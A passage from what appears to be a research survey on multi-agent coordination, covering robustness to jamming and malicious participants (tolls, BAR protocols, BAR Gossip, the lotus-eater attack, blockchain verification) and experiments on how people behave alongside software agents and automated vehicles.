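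The pattern of lost links matters more than their number. Singh and Brown prove that if at least one agent in every pair can see the other, marginal-contribution payoffs keep the 50% guarantee at any equilibrium the agents reach. Many links can therefore fail in one direction without weakening the guarantee. It is more dangerous when two agents can't see each other, because both may go to the same site and have no reason to leave. A designer with a limited number of secure links should give every pair a link in one direction before giving any pair links in both.

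Some tasks are less sensitive to jamming. If each extra agent at a site adds at least as much as the one before, as when a heavy job needs many hands, Singh and Brown show that agents who ignore each other have as good a guarantee as any design could provide. For tasks in which extra agents add less and less but always something, Singh, Wesley and Brown (2025), in *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks*, found numerically that the payoffs that work best under full communication remain close to the best available when some or all agents unexpectedly lose sight of the others.

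Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017), in *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?*, show that losing contact with an agent can be harmful even if that agent hardly affects one's own payoff. They construct problems in which one agent loses sight of another whose actions can change its payoff only by a tiny amount. Whatever reasonable estimate the first agent uses for the missing information, every equilibrium can become arbitrarily bad, and log-linear learning doesn't prevent this. Each misjudged move lowers the total only slightly, but the losses can add up in a problem with many possible joint actions. Brown and colleagues prove that the number of joint actions limits the damage. It can be safer for more agents to lose the information. If all agents share one objective and all lose sight of the same unimportant agent, log-linear learning still leads to good outcomes, because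 they all misjudge the situation in the same way.

### Can randomness protect against jamming?

In the example with ten patrols, each jammed patrol prefers the main site by only 0.01, so even a little randomness would send about half of them to their own sites. Seaton and Brown prove that the worst cases are always near-ties of this kind. They define D as the total value someone would have to add to the sites to make the best joint action an equilibrium. If the most valuable site is worth 1, the guarantee with k jammed agents improves to 1/(k + 1 − D), up to a maximum of 1/2. In one of their simulations with log-linear learning, jammed agents achieved 9% of the optimum when they chose almost without error and 46% at the best level of randomness.

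That simulation doesn't show how much the randomness would reduce performance when communication works. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *Randomization to Balance Performance under Nominal and Compromised Communication*, look for one setting that works with or without jamming, since an operator may not be able to change the agents' programs once the jamming starts. They describe randomness by the temperature, 1/β.

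Their main example has 100 agents. One of them always covers a central site worth 1. Each of the other 99 can go to the central site, to sites of its own worth 0.75 and 0.25, or to any of 25 nearly worthless sites. In the best arrangement, all 99 cover their 0.75 sites. Hill and colleagues pick a temperature of 0.107, and their formulas also give the results for other settings:

| Temperature | Share of optimum, normal conditions | Share of optimum, all agents jammed |
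|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 100% | 1.3% |
| 0.107 | 97% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 61% | 21% |

A small amount of randomness reduces the value agents achieve in normal conditions by 3% and makes the jammed result more than seven times better, though 90% of the value is still lost. Doubling the temperature roughly doubles what the jammed agents achieve, but causes a very large loss in normal conditions.

Hill and colleagues prove that every problem has a temperature that keeps normal performance as close to the optimum as the operator likes and jammed performance above zero. This guarantee is weak, because "above zero" could mean 1%. They also prove that no method of choosing the temperature, even one tailored to each problem, can guarantee any fixed level of performance under jamming. This is because an agent may have thousands of worthless options. At a moderate temperature, it picks one of them most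 of the time, even though each is unlikely on its own. Lowering the temperature prevents this, but then all the jammed agents crowd onto the central site again.

Designers can reduce the problem by removing poor options before the agents start work. Without the 25 nearly worthless sites, a temperature of 0.2 would give 93% of the optimum in normal conditions and 23% under jamming.

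## Can payments and protocols keep self-interested people cooperating when some participants are malicious?

They can, within limits. A toll can lead selfish people to the best placement of jobs if the designer knows how much they mind paying. A protocol, a fixed set of steps for exchanging messages, can make it in selfish participants' interest to cooperate as long as only a limited number of participants are malicious. Both depend on the designer knowing what selfish people want. An attacker can also exploit the incentives, for example by being generous to some participants so that they stop helping the rest.

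### How a toll works and what it needs

A marginal-cost toll charges people for the delay they cause others. It makes selfish people choose as altruistic agents would, provided they mind a unit of toll as much as a unit of delay. In the earlier example, one unit of jobs shares a steady server with delay 1 and a variable server with delay equal to its load x. The toll is x on the variable server and zero on the steady one, so the jobs split evenly and the average delay falls from 1 to 3/4.

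The toll alone doesn't make these people better off. Each job on the variable server now has a wait of 1/2 and a toll of 1/2, while each job on the steady server has a wait of 1, so wait plus toll is still 1 for everyone. The whole gain goes to whoever collects the tolls, and people benefit only if they get the money back in some form.

To set the toll, the designer needs to know each server's delay curve, its current load, and how sensitive people are to money, but doesn't need a map of the network. Someone who minds the toll s times as much as delay compares x + sx on the variable server with 1 on the other. If s is 1/2 for everyone, two thirds of the jobs use the variable server, and if s is 2, one third do. The average delay is 7/9 in both cases, which is worse than the optimal 3/4 but better than with no toll.

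In other cases a toll can increase delay. Suppose only half a unit of jobs arrives. Without the toll, selfish users all choose the variable server, which is already the best placement, and the average delay is 0.5. With the toll and s = 2, a third of a unit stays there and the rest moves to the steady server, so the average delay rises to 0.556.

Brown and Marden prove that a reduced toll never increases total delay on parallel roads or servers. The designer sets the toll as if everyone were as sensitive to it as the most sensitive user, so less sensitive users respond too little. If they mind tolls half as much as the most sensitive users do, and delay rises linearly with traffic, then by Brown and Marden's formula total delay is at worst just under 7% above the optimum, compared with 33% without tolls.

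### Why no toll rule is safe on every network

Brown and Marden's result, mentioned earlier, applies to any toll that is chosen without knowledge of the network and based only on a road's own delay curve. If such a toll improves the worst case over all networks, it must increase delay on at least one of them. The result allows for users who hardly mind paying.

The proof begins with small networks where selfish drivers already reach the optimum. A harmless toll has to leave the traffic there unchanged. In one of these networks, two roads in a row run beside a single road with the same total delay, so the tolls on the two roads must add up to the toll on the single one. Such tests rule out everything except tolls of the form

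κ₁ × delay + κ₂ × load × (rate at which delay grows with load)

where κ₁ and κ₂ are constants. The first part only makes delay count for more or less, which doesn't change anyone's choice of road. The second part is the marginal-cost toll, and any amount of it can do harm on the network with a turn restriction described earlier, once the delays are suitably adjusted. Drivers who respond to the toll then take the long detour, as the altruistic traffic did, and drivers who hardly notice it crowd onto both busy roads.

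The problem remains even if everyone is equally sensitive to tolls, as long as the designer doesn't know how sensitive they are. Brown and Marden show that in that case, the tolls with the best worst-case guarantee perform worst on networks where they increase delay. A designer who knows the network, the amount of traffic and everyone's sensitivity can calculate fixed tolls that produce the best result, but no fixed toll guarantees it when any of these is unknown.

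### Why ordinary incentives fail against malice

Tolls belong to mechanism design, the theory of choosing rules and payments so that self-interested behaviour produces the outcome the designer wants. Designers usually aim for incentive compatibility, where each participant does best by following the rules. This approach assumes that everyone wants something the designer can offer or take away. An attacker who wants the system to fail may pay a fee and attack anyway.

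In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is the best choice whatever the others do. Suppose three bidders value an object at 10, 8 and 3. If the third is malicious and bids 100, that bidder wins, pays 10 and loses 7. The honest bidders have no reason to change their bids, but the object goes to the person who values it least. *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) uses an auction spoiled in this way to show that preserving people's incentives doesn't guarantee the intended outcome.

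A malicious player can also ruin an equilibrium that would otherwise be excellent. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, describes a group of agents at a bargaining table. If they all stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. With ten agents, the possible outcomes include:

| | Each agent who stays | Each agent who leaves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
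| All stay | 2 | – | 20 |
| One leaves | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All leave | – | 1 | 10 |

Everyone staying is a Nash equilibrium, and no group could gain by leaving together either. But one malicious agent can leave, which lowers its own payoff by 1 and the other nine agents' total payoff by 18. Everyone leaving is also an equilibrium. A malicious agent can't hurt anyone there, because an agent who leaves always gets 1, but that is half of what each agent gets when everyone stays.

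### Three ways to allow for malice

Eliaz's repair starts with a stronger kind of equilibrium, the k-fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium. Each ordinary player's action is the best choice whoever the faulty players are and whatever they do, as long as there are at most k of them and the other ordinary players keep to the plan. Faulty players may be mistaken or malicious. When k = 0, this is a Nash equilibrium. When k = n − 1, where n is the number of players, each player's action must be best whatever everyone else does.

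Eliaz also requires the outcome to remain one the designer wants even if any k players depart from the equilibrium. The auction meets the condition on incentives but not this one. *Safe Implementation*, a 2023 working paper, describes Eliaz's article as one of the few that consider what mechanisms do when people depart from the predicted behaviour.

Eliaz proves that a designer can achieve both conditions when there are at least three players and k is less than n/2 − 1. The proof uses a kind of vote. With seven players, of whom up to two may be faulty, each player announces everyone's preferences, an outcome and a number:

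- If at least five players agree on the preferences and on an outcome that the designer would choose for them, that outcome stands. Two faulty players can't block it.
- If exactly four agree, the other three can overturn the outcome by all naming the same alternative. They can do so only if, according to the preferences the four announced, none of the three would prefer the alternative. An honest player gains from joining such a protest only if the four have misreported the preferences, and at least one of the three must be honest.
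- In all other cases, the player with the highest number picks the outcome. This makes disagreement unstable, since anyone unhappy with the result could name a higher number.

The players must know each other's preferences, but the designer need not. The designer's goal must also meet two conditions. First, if all players but one agree on the best outcome, the designer must accept it. Second, the designer can drop an outcome after preferences change only if there is an alternative that more than k players had ranked no higher than that outcome, and at least one of those players now prefers the alternative. The second condition prevents a few faulty players from forcing a change on their own.

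The BAR model of Aiyer and colleagues divides participants into Byzantine, altruistic and rational. Byzantine participants may do anything. Rational ones follow the protocol unless they would benefit from departing from it, according to a utility function (a list of gains and losses) that the designer knows. Altruistic ones run the program they were given even when they could gain by changing it. "Obedient" is a clearer name for them, because "altruistic" has a broader meaning elsewhere in the theory of congestion.

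A BAR protocol must provide its guarantees to every participant who isn't Byzantine. In the strictest kind, following every step is also each rational participant's best choice. Aiyer and colleagues assume that rational participants expect the Byzantine ones to do as much harm as they can, don't collude, and follow the protocol when they have nothing to gain by deviating. They classify anyone who colludes as Byzantine.

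The backup system relies on evidence that participants sign. If a computer signs a promise to store a file and later signs a reply containing the wrong data, the two messages together prove misbehaviour. Silence is harder to punish because outsiders can't tell who is at fault. A computer that doesn't get an expected message therefore stops serving the computer that should have sent it, and can assign extra work to one that replies late. Where the protocol allows a choice between two messages, it makes both take the same resources to send, so that nobody gains by sending the less useful one. The prototype backed up 100 megabytes to ten computers in under four minutes, with recovery guaranteed even if three of them failed.

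In 2006, Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern proposed a third repair, which separates two kinds of protection. An equilibrium is k-resilient if no group of up to k players can gain by deviating together. It is t-immune if up to t players can deviate in any way without making anyone else worse off. A (k,t)-robust equilibrium combines the two. In the formal version in *Gamu Blue* (2024), no member of a coalition of up to k players can gain by deviating, no matter what up to t other players do.

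Having all ten agents stay at the bargaining table is k-resilient for every k, but it isn't even 1-immune. Having them all leave is (k,t)-robust as long as k + t is less than ten, because a coalition could gain only if all ten stayed.

Many games have no (k,t)-robust equilibrium. Vilaça, Denysyuk and Rodrigues (2012), in *Asynchrony and Collusion in the N-party BAR Transfer Problem*, report an earlier proof that none exists when sending a message lowers the sender's payoff and both k and t are above zero. A robust strategy must be the best reply to every possible attack, but if a malicious recipient is going to ignore a message, the sender does better not to send it. BAR protocols avoid this problem by assuming that selfish participants prepare for the worst case, so their strategy doesn't have to be the best one in every case.

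### How BAR Gossip makes sharing worthwhile

*BAR Gossip*, by Li, Clement and colleagues, applied the BAR model to live video. A broadcaster divides the stream into small pieces called updates and sends each to a few randomly chosen viewers, who pass it on to others before it expires. Each viewer wants the whole stream but would rather not use bandwidth to send it to others. In ordinary gossip protocols, a selfish viewer can receive updates without passing any on.

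BAR Gossip's main tool is the balanced exchange, in which two viewers trade updates one for one. If one has ten that the other needs and the other has five to offer in return, each sends five. The exchange has four steps:

1. **Choosing a partner.** A viewer's signature on the round number determines its partner through a calculation that the partner can check. Each viewer has only one valid signature for a given message, so it can't keep trying until it gets a partner it likes.
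2. **Comparing lists.** The viewer who starts the exchange first sends a digital fingerprint of its list of updates. It reveals the list only after seeing the other viewer's, and the fingerprint would expose any change made in between.
3. **Swapping updates.** Each viewer sends the agreed number of updates in encrypted form.
4. **Swapping keys.** Each sends the key that unlocks its updates. A viewer who hasn't received a key can ask for it, and Li and colleagues rely on credible threats to make selfish viewers complete the trade.

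By the last step, both viewers have used most of the bandwidth the trade requires, so keeping back a small key would save very little.

Viewers sign their messages, and each message sent while comparing lists and swapping updates includes a fingerprint of the one before it. A viewer who agrees to send one set of updates and then sends another has therefore signed proof of their misbehaviour, which is enough for the system to expel them. Expulsion matters to selfish viewers because they want the rest of the stream. The threat is weaker near the end of a broadcast, and Li and colleagues leave open how much this matters when viewers know the ending time.

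Balanced exchange does little for a viewer who has fallen behind and has nothing to trade. A second procedure, the optimistic push, lets a viewer offer recent updates in the hope of getting older ones they still need. A recipient with nothing useful to return must send junk data of similar size, so pretending to have nothing saves no bandwidth.

In the tests, viewers received over 99% of updates when everyone was selfish and nobody colluded, and over 95% when up to 40% colluded. When 20% were Byzantine, the remaining selfish viewers still received over 93%. These results assume that nobody can join under several identities. The prototype allowed one identity per internet address, but an attacker with many addresses could get around that limit.

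### The lotus-eater attack

*The Lotus-Eater Attack* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2008) shows how an attacker can defeat BAR Gossip by giving some viewers nearly every update they need. Those viewers then have little reason to trade, much as the sailors in the *Odyssey* who eat the lotus no longer care about going home. As a result, everyone else has fewer partners and misses updates. The attacker can also change the favoured group over time, which would make the stream unreliable for everyone.

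Kash and colleagues simulated 250 viewers, with the broadcaster sending each update to 12 of them. A viewer needed more than 93% of the updates for the stream to be usable. The attacker tried to satisfy 70% of the viewers, including its own, and left out the rest:

| Attack | Share of viewers the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Its viewers do nothing useful | 42% |
| They give away extra updates during normal exchanges | 22% |
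| They can send updates to favoured viewers at any time | 4% |

An attacker with 4% of the viewers controls ten viewers, who together get 39% of all updates directly from the broadcaster because it sends each update to 12 viewers. If the attacker passes these updates to the viewers it favours, they trade less than the other viewers need them to. The favoured viewers receive near-perfect service, so they have no selfish reason to complain.

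Other systems are vulnerable if participants stop helping once they have what they want. In a system that pays for services with its own currency, an attacker can give money to the few people who offer a rare service, who may then stop working. BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, is harder to damage because most of its users download more than they upload. An attacker who sends them data may end up helping the system as a whole.

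Kash and colleagues propose four kinds of defence. The first is to spread resources widely enough that the system can survive losing any few participants, for any reason. The second is to make people harder to satisfy. For example, suitable coding makes almost any new piece of a file useful, so participants can keep trading with more partners. Limiting the supply of internal currency can also make it too expensive to satisfy many people at once.

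The third defence relies on obedient viewers, who run the standard software unchanged, to report anyone who gives them too much. Selfish viewers wouldn't report a generous partner. The signed messages from an exchange would prove the excess, and the system could expel the giver. This defence needs enough obedient viewers and a limit on generosity that doesn't slow the system too much.

The last defence is to have satisfied participants keep giving a little. Kash and colleagues raised the maximum size of an optimistic push from 2 updates to 10. This increased the share of viewers the attacker needed from 4% to 15% in one case and from 22% to 40% in another. But selfish viewers might refuse to make such large pushes if they often got junk in return, and Byzantine viewers could demand more work from others. A milder change lets viewers give one more update than they receive and raises the push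 limit to 4. Against an attacker restricted to normal exchanges, this increased the share of viewers needed by almost half.

The attack works because the BAR analysis doesn't consider cooperation between Byzantine and selfish participants. The favoured viewers never agree to help the attacker, but following their own interests has the same effect.

### Checking blocks on a blockchain

Blockchains have revived interest in these ideas because they pay strangers to maintain a shared record of transactions. In one common design, participants vote on each new block of transactions, and the block enters the record if enough of them endorse it. Checking a block takes effort, so each participant would rather endorse it unchecked and rely on the others. If everyone does this, invalid blocks enter the record. Researchers call this problem the verifier's dilemma.

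*BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (Reynouard, Laraki and Gorelkina, 2024) analyses the dilemma with a weaker equilibrium than (k,t)-robustness. In a BAR Nash equilibrium, each selfish participant chooses the action with the best worst-case payoff, given what the obedient and other selfish participants do and assuming the Byzantine participants do whatever hurts it most. Unlike a (k,t)-robust equilibrium, this equilibrium exists in every game with finitely many players and actions, if players can randomize.

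Their example is a company with two servers for remote work. The slow server always gives a payoff of 1, while the fast one gives 2 unless too many people connect, in which case it gives nothing. Suppose there are ten employees, two of them Byzantine, and the fast server can handle five people. If five ordinary employees use it, one Byzantine employee can crash it by joining. In a BAR Nash equilibrium, three ordinary employees use the fast server and the other five use the slow one. The fast server then works even if both Byzantine employees join, and a fourth ordinary employee who joined would risk getting nothing.

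This equilibrium depends on the number of Byzantine employees. If there were only one, a fourth ordinary employee could safely use the fast server. Reynouard and colleagues therefore call an equilibrium locally stable if it still holds after small changes in the numbers of Byzantine and selfish participants, and globally stable if it holds for all numbers from zero up to fixed limits.

In one analysis of the standard voting protocol, honest checking is almost never an equilibrium and is never stable, while endorsing without checking is globally stable. Fines for visible violations make honest checking locally stable. But without malicious participants, there may be no invalid blocks to find, and checking is again a waste of effort.

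Reynouard and colleagues discourage participants from endorsing blocks without checking them by planting deliberate errors and fining those who miss them. Suppose a check costs 1 cent, and 1% of blocks contain a planted error. A participant who never checks saves 1 cent per block but has a 1% chance of paying the fine, so any fine above $1 makes checking worthwhile. With suitable fines and errors, honest checking becomes globally stable, and endorsing without checking is no longer an equilibrium. An earlier proposal recommended an action to each participant individually, but it required knowing exactly how many participants were Byzantine and how many were selfish.

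### What if the designer misjudges what people want?

All these BAR protocols need a utility function for the selfish participants, but people often have motives that a simple one leaves out. Halpern cites a study of the file-sharing network Gnutella in which almost 70% of users shared no files and the top 1% of hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. If users cared only about downloads, bandwidth and legal risk, nobody would share. Halpern suggests that the most active hosts may enjoy providing music to everyone else.

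Martin and Jung (2018), in *Rationality-proof consensus*, reply that the protocol can still tolerate people whose motives the designer has misjudged, because they count towards the limit on Byzantine participants. This is correct, but each such person reduces the number of real attackers the protocol can tolerate. Aiyer and colleagues designed their backup system for groups such as 500 students in a dormitory, where the protocol tolerates up to 166 Byzantine computers. If 100 students delete other people's files because they worry about what the files contain, the protocol can withstand only 66 attackers. If 170 students do so, the guarantee fails even without an attacker.

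The reply is most convincing when the misjudged people are few and deviate for unrelated reasons. But a motive the designer overlooked may affect many people at once, so the number of deviators could suddenly exceed the limit. Basing the limit on how often computers fail or attackers break in would therefore be risky.

The designer can include more motives in the utility function, but the protocol then has to withstand more kinds of selfish behaviour, and the proof gets longer. Martin and Jung give the example of blockchains where people must make a deposit before they can produce blocks and earn rewards. Existing producers earn less when someone new joins, so they have a reason to leave the newcomer's deposit out of the record. In Martin and Jung's protocol, participants can report a producer who does this. The producer loses the reward for that block if the number of reports exceeds the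 maximum number of Byzantine participants, so false reports from Byzantine participants alone cannot cause the loss.

A system with enough participants can sometimes do without knowledge of people's utilities. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, start from a (k,t)-robust equilibrium that relies on a mediator, a trusted third party who passes information between the players. They ask when the players could achieve the same result by exchanging messages among themselves. If up to two players may collude and up to three may be malicious, their conditions require these numbers of players:

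| What the players have | General condition | Players needed for k = 2, t = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Private links only, utilities unknown | n > 3k + 3t | 16 |
| Known utilities and a way to punish deviators | n > 2k + 3t | 14 |
| Cryptography | n > k + 3t | 12 |
| Cryptography and a trusted directory of public keys | n > k + t | 6 |

In the last two rows, a player can gain a very small amount by deviating. With fewer players than a row requires, some games still work, but this isn't guaranteed in general. The directory greatly reduces the number of players needed, but the players must trust it instead of the mediator.

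Assuming that no attacker responds to incentives can also be too pessimistic. *Building Regular Registers with Rational Malicious Servers and Anonymous Clients* (Del Pozzo, Bonomi and colleagues, 2017) studies attackers who have taken over some of the servers that store copies of a shared value. They want to give users false values but also keep their access to the true one. Some users can detect a false answer and have the server excluded, and because users are anonymous, the attackers can't tell which ones.

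Suppose an attacker gains 1 from a successful lie, loses 9 if excluded, and gains nothing extra from answering honestly. Lying is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 10%. Above that, the attacker does better by answering correctly, and nobody needs to know how many servers are compromised, provided at least one honest server is always running. The threat of exclusion doesn't deter an attacker who no longer needs access and wants only to do damage.

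## Do people respond to machines as the models assume?

In experiments with simple route choices, groups of people split between roads almost as the models predict, even though few individuals always pick the best option. The models are less accurate when people bargain, share the cost of a common good or weigh small risks. People also learn what a machine will do and change their behaviour, so a rule that works well at first may not keep working.

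### Sharing roads with software agents

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, ran a congestion game with people. In each of 40 rounds, twenty players chose between two identical roads and earned more for shorter trips. A road with n players took 20 + 4n minutes, so in equilibrium ten players use each road and every trip takes 60 minutes.

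In 12 all-human groups of 20, the average trip took about 62 minutes. Half of these groups saw both roads' travel times from the previous round. The other half learned only which road had been less crowded and got a warning that others might switch to it, yet they did just as well. So people can balance the roads without seeing every delay, as they do in Brown's model. But this is an easy test, because 20 players choosing roads by coin toss would also average 62 minutes.

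Another 24 groups, with 240 more people, are more informative. In each group, 5, 10 or 15 of the 20 players were software agents running on a language model. The agents nearly always avoided the road that had been less crowded in the previous round, which left room there for people. People knew that some players were AI-controlled, but not how many or which ones.

| Agents among 20 players | People on the road agents avoid, in equilibrium | People on that road, in the experiment | People's average trip (minutes) | Agents' average trip (minutes) |
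|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 65% | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 100% | 83% | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 100% | 91% | 43.5 | 80.2 |

People needed time to get this close. With 15 agents, the share of people on the emptier road rose from 62% in rounds 2 to 5 to 95% in the last ten rounds. They didn't need to know how many of the players were machines. When agents made up 25%, 50% and 75% of the players, people guessed 63%, 67% and 69% on average. They may simply have learned from their own trips, since they changed roads 73% of the time after a slow trip and 22% of the time after a fast one.

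The study had only eight groups for each number of agents, and the researchers changed some procedures after seeing early results. Still, the equilibrium predicts fairly well where the crowd ends up.

It describes individuals less well. In the all-human groups, some people kept choosing the road that had been less crowded and others kept avoiding it, and these habits were stable from the first half of a session to the second. Ezaki and colleagues suggest that this variety may keep the roads balanced, though their experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

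### When people choose noisily

The main alternative to perfect best response is quantal response, in which people pick better options more often than worse ones but don't always pick the best. The usual formula is the one from log-linear learning, with delays in place of payoffs and λ in place of β. The chance of picking an option with delay d is proportional to exp(−λd), and people approach perfect best response as λ grows. In a quantal response equilibrium, people's choices produce the delays they are responding to.

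A plan that relies on people responding perfectly can fail when their responses are noisy. In the earlier example, an attack of strength 1 hits one of two servers that share two units of jobs, and machines run 0.75 units, exactly enough for the best possible result. A designer who expects perfect responses could commit all 0.75 units to the attacked server in advance, since people should then all use the other one.

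Now suppose λ = 2, so that someone choosing between two servers picks one that is slower by 0.5 about 27% of the time. About 15% of the people's jobs end up on the attacked server, which raises its load to 0.94:

| Average delay | People respond perfectly | People respond noisily (λ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| No machines | 1.5 | 1.444 |
| Machines follow the fixed plan | 1.4375 | 1.472 |
| Machines respond to current loads | 1.4375 | 1.4375 |

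When people respond noisily, the fixed plan is worse than having no machines at all. If people responded perfectly, too many would leave the attacked server. Noise already corrects much of that, so the plan's further correction goes too far.

Machines that compare marginal costs at the current loads avoid this mistake. They move 0.34 units to the other server, which returns the attacked server's load to 0.75. Noise even reduces the number of machines needed for the best result, from 37.5% of all jobs to 14.5%, because people no longer cancel out everything a small fleet does.

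The thresholds below which a fleet achieves nothing (Brown's and Sharma and Williamson's) therefore depend on people responding perfectly. The guarantees for leader strategies such as Largest Latency First, which fix the fleet's placement in advance, depend on this too. Brown's proof that more machine control never hurts compares exact equilibria, so it doesn't cover people whose responses are noisy. In this example, though, machines that respond to current loads still help.

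In *Human-Agent Decision-making*, Kraus (2016) describes a software agent that gave people truthful but partial information to influence which road they took. The agent scored significantly higher when it modeled their choices as noisy (quantal response) than when it modeled them as perfectly rational. In a second game, where people were trying to make a profit, the noisy model had no significant advantage. Kraus suggests that people find it easier to maximize money than to save time. If so, congestion models are especially likely to need an allowance for noise, since the people in them are usually trying to avoid delays.

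### Negotiating with an equilibrium player

Kraus's group also built agents that followed equilibrium strategies in negotiations with people, and most of these agents did badly. One agent, which negotiated a fishing dispute between Canada and Spain, never compromised because its equilibrium offer never changed. The people negotiating with it became frustrated, and the talks often ended without an agreement.

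The researchers then let the agent demand more in its opening offer and accept slightly less than its equilibrium share. This version scored higher than people did in both roles, but the difference was statistically significant in only one.

In another game, players traded resources under agreements that nobody could enforce. The equilibrium strategy was to break every agreement, and an agent that did so usually failed to reach its goal. In a third game, players could reveal private information before bargaining. The equilibrium agent made such selfish final offers that people rejected most of them, even though doing so lowered their own scores. People outscored this agent, and an agent that had learned from data how people respond outscored both.

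The exception was a game in which two service providers competed for one customer. An equilibrium agent playing the customer outscored people in the United States, Israel and China. Kraus thinks the competition made people accept offers they would otherwise have refused. The same kind of agent did worse than people when it played a provider, because it expected human customers to reach a goal whenever they had the resources, and they often didn't. It outscored people once the researchers added a probability that the customer would fail.

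A congestion game is more like the exception, because each person competes with many others, makes one simple choice and has no offer to reject. The protocols from the previous section are more vulnerable to departures from self-interest, since they rely on selfish participants never giving up a gain to punish someone. Under them, a person who refuses a profitable exchange because it seems unfair would count as Byzantine.

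### Cooperating in groups that include bots

Many people also give up money to help a group. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had groups of three people and one program play ten rounds of a public-goods game. Each round, players received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The pot grew by half and was split four ways, so each token returned only 0.375 to the player who gave it. Purely selfish players would give nothing. The 236 people gave 40 to 50 tokens on average at the start and still gave 30 to 40 by the end.

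Labelling the fourth player as a human or an AI made little difference to people's contributions, with an effect smaller than 5 tokens. Contributions also did not differ significantly between groups whose program always gave everything, matched the group's average or gave nothing. They depended more on what people and the rest of their group had given in the previous round. But people saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell which player was free-riding. They may respond differently to a machine whose actions they can see.

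Bots can have a larger effect when they change how a group is connected. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), 1,024 people played a public-goods game on 64 networks. When bots intervened in people's choice of partners, the cooperation rate rose from 60.4% to 79.4% over the game.

Machines can also help people who want the same outcome but can't reach it. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, put 4,000 people into 230 networks with 20 positions each. Every player had to pick one of three colours so that no two neighbours matched. Players saw only their neighbours' colours, and each network had five minutes to succeed. Groups often got stuck when conflicts remained but no player could reduce them by changing only their own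 colour.

In some networks, bots took three of the positions. They picked the colour with the fewest conflicts, but some chose at random 10% or 30% of the time. Only one of the nine combinations of randomness and position clearly helped. Bots that were random 10% of the time and held the best-connected positions cut the median time to a solution from 232 seconds to 103. These groups solved 17 of 20 networks, compared with 20 of 30 for people alone. The bots also led their well-connected human neighbours to experiment more, which helped resolve conflicts in other parts of the network.

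The result for that combination (P = 0.015) would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons. But a test across all the treatments also found a difference, and the bots worked about as well in another experiment with 340 people who knew they were playing with bots.

Best response also fails to describe how people adjust when they choose between a safe option and a better one that requires others to join in. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues studied this choice on two kinds of network in *Coordination on Networks* (2013). Simulated players reached the better outcome more often on tightly clustered networks, but real people did not. The simulations matched the laboratory results only after the researchers replaced the simulated players' rule with the one people had used.

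### Driving with automated assistance

A machine can change how people treat each other even when it isn't a separate player. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 150 pairs of people drive small robot cars over the internet. In each of ten rounds, the two cars approached each other on a single-lane road, and drivers earned more the sooner they arrived. A driver who left the road to give way lost time, but the cars crashed if neither did, so the fair solution was to take turns giving way.

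Some cars braked automatically before an obstacle, while others steered around it at the last moment. The table shows how often one driver gave way to the other, and how often this was part of taking turns:

| | One driver gives way | Drivers take turns | Drivers take turns, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |

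In the last column, drivers could send each other "Go ahead" and "Thank you!".

Drivers responded to automatic steering in line with the theory of self-interest. When the car avoids a head-on crash by itself, driving straight on is never worse for the driver than giving way, and almost all of them drove straight on. They also earned more this way because they arrived sooner.

Two other results fit the models' assumption less well. Some cars had both kinds of assistance, which made automatic swerving slower than giving way. Taking turns would then have been the best strategy, but drivers did so in only 5.3% of rounds, even when they could send messages. For another 15 pairs of drivers, the researchers switched off the automatic steering after five rounds. Drivers could crash head-on again, but their behaviour didn't change significantly in the remaining five rounds. The test was small, but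 it suggests that people may be slow to respond when a designer withdraws a machine.

*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* repeated the driving game with 240 people and compared physical cars with virtual ones. It found that physical realism made people more considerate, but the self-interest that came with automatic steering outweighed this effect.

### Learning to exploit cautious machines

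Engineers often design a vehicle to be safe whatever people do, so it always gives way. *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2023) uses a mathematical model and simulations to show how people could come to exploit this. In the model, a person and a vehicle are each either cautious or aggressive whenever they meet. People gradually move towards whichever has worked better for them, but they ignore rare accidents.

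In a setting like a junction with stop signs, a person who meets a cautious vehicle gets a payoff of 65.5 from being cautious and 96.8 from being aggressive. A person who meets an aggressive vehicle gets 17.9 from being cautious and −69.2 from being aggressive. If the vehicles are always cautious, everyone eventually becomes aggressive. If 90% of people start out cautious, the risk rises from about 81 accidents per 100,000 encounters to 109.

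The two choices pay a person equally when vehicles are cautious 73.6% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' rule uses this number. The vehicles are cautious less often than that while many people are aggressive, then approach 73.6% as people become cautious. Another method, the equilibrium mix, keeps both people and vehicles cautious 73.6% of the time. Their figures give these long-run results:

| Vehicles' rule | People who are cautious | Accidents per 100,000 encounters | Average payoff |
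|---|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 0% | 109 | 57.4 |
| Equilibrium mix | 73.6% | 95 | 52.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues' rule | 100% | 86 | 63.4 |

In the model, constant caution is the safest rule on a narrow road with falling rocks and when changing lanes at high speed, but it is less safe than the alternative in ordinary lane changes. In the first two cases, the model assumes that an encounter is most dangerous when both sides are aggressive and least dangerous when exactly one is.

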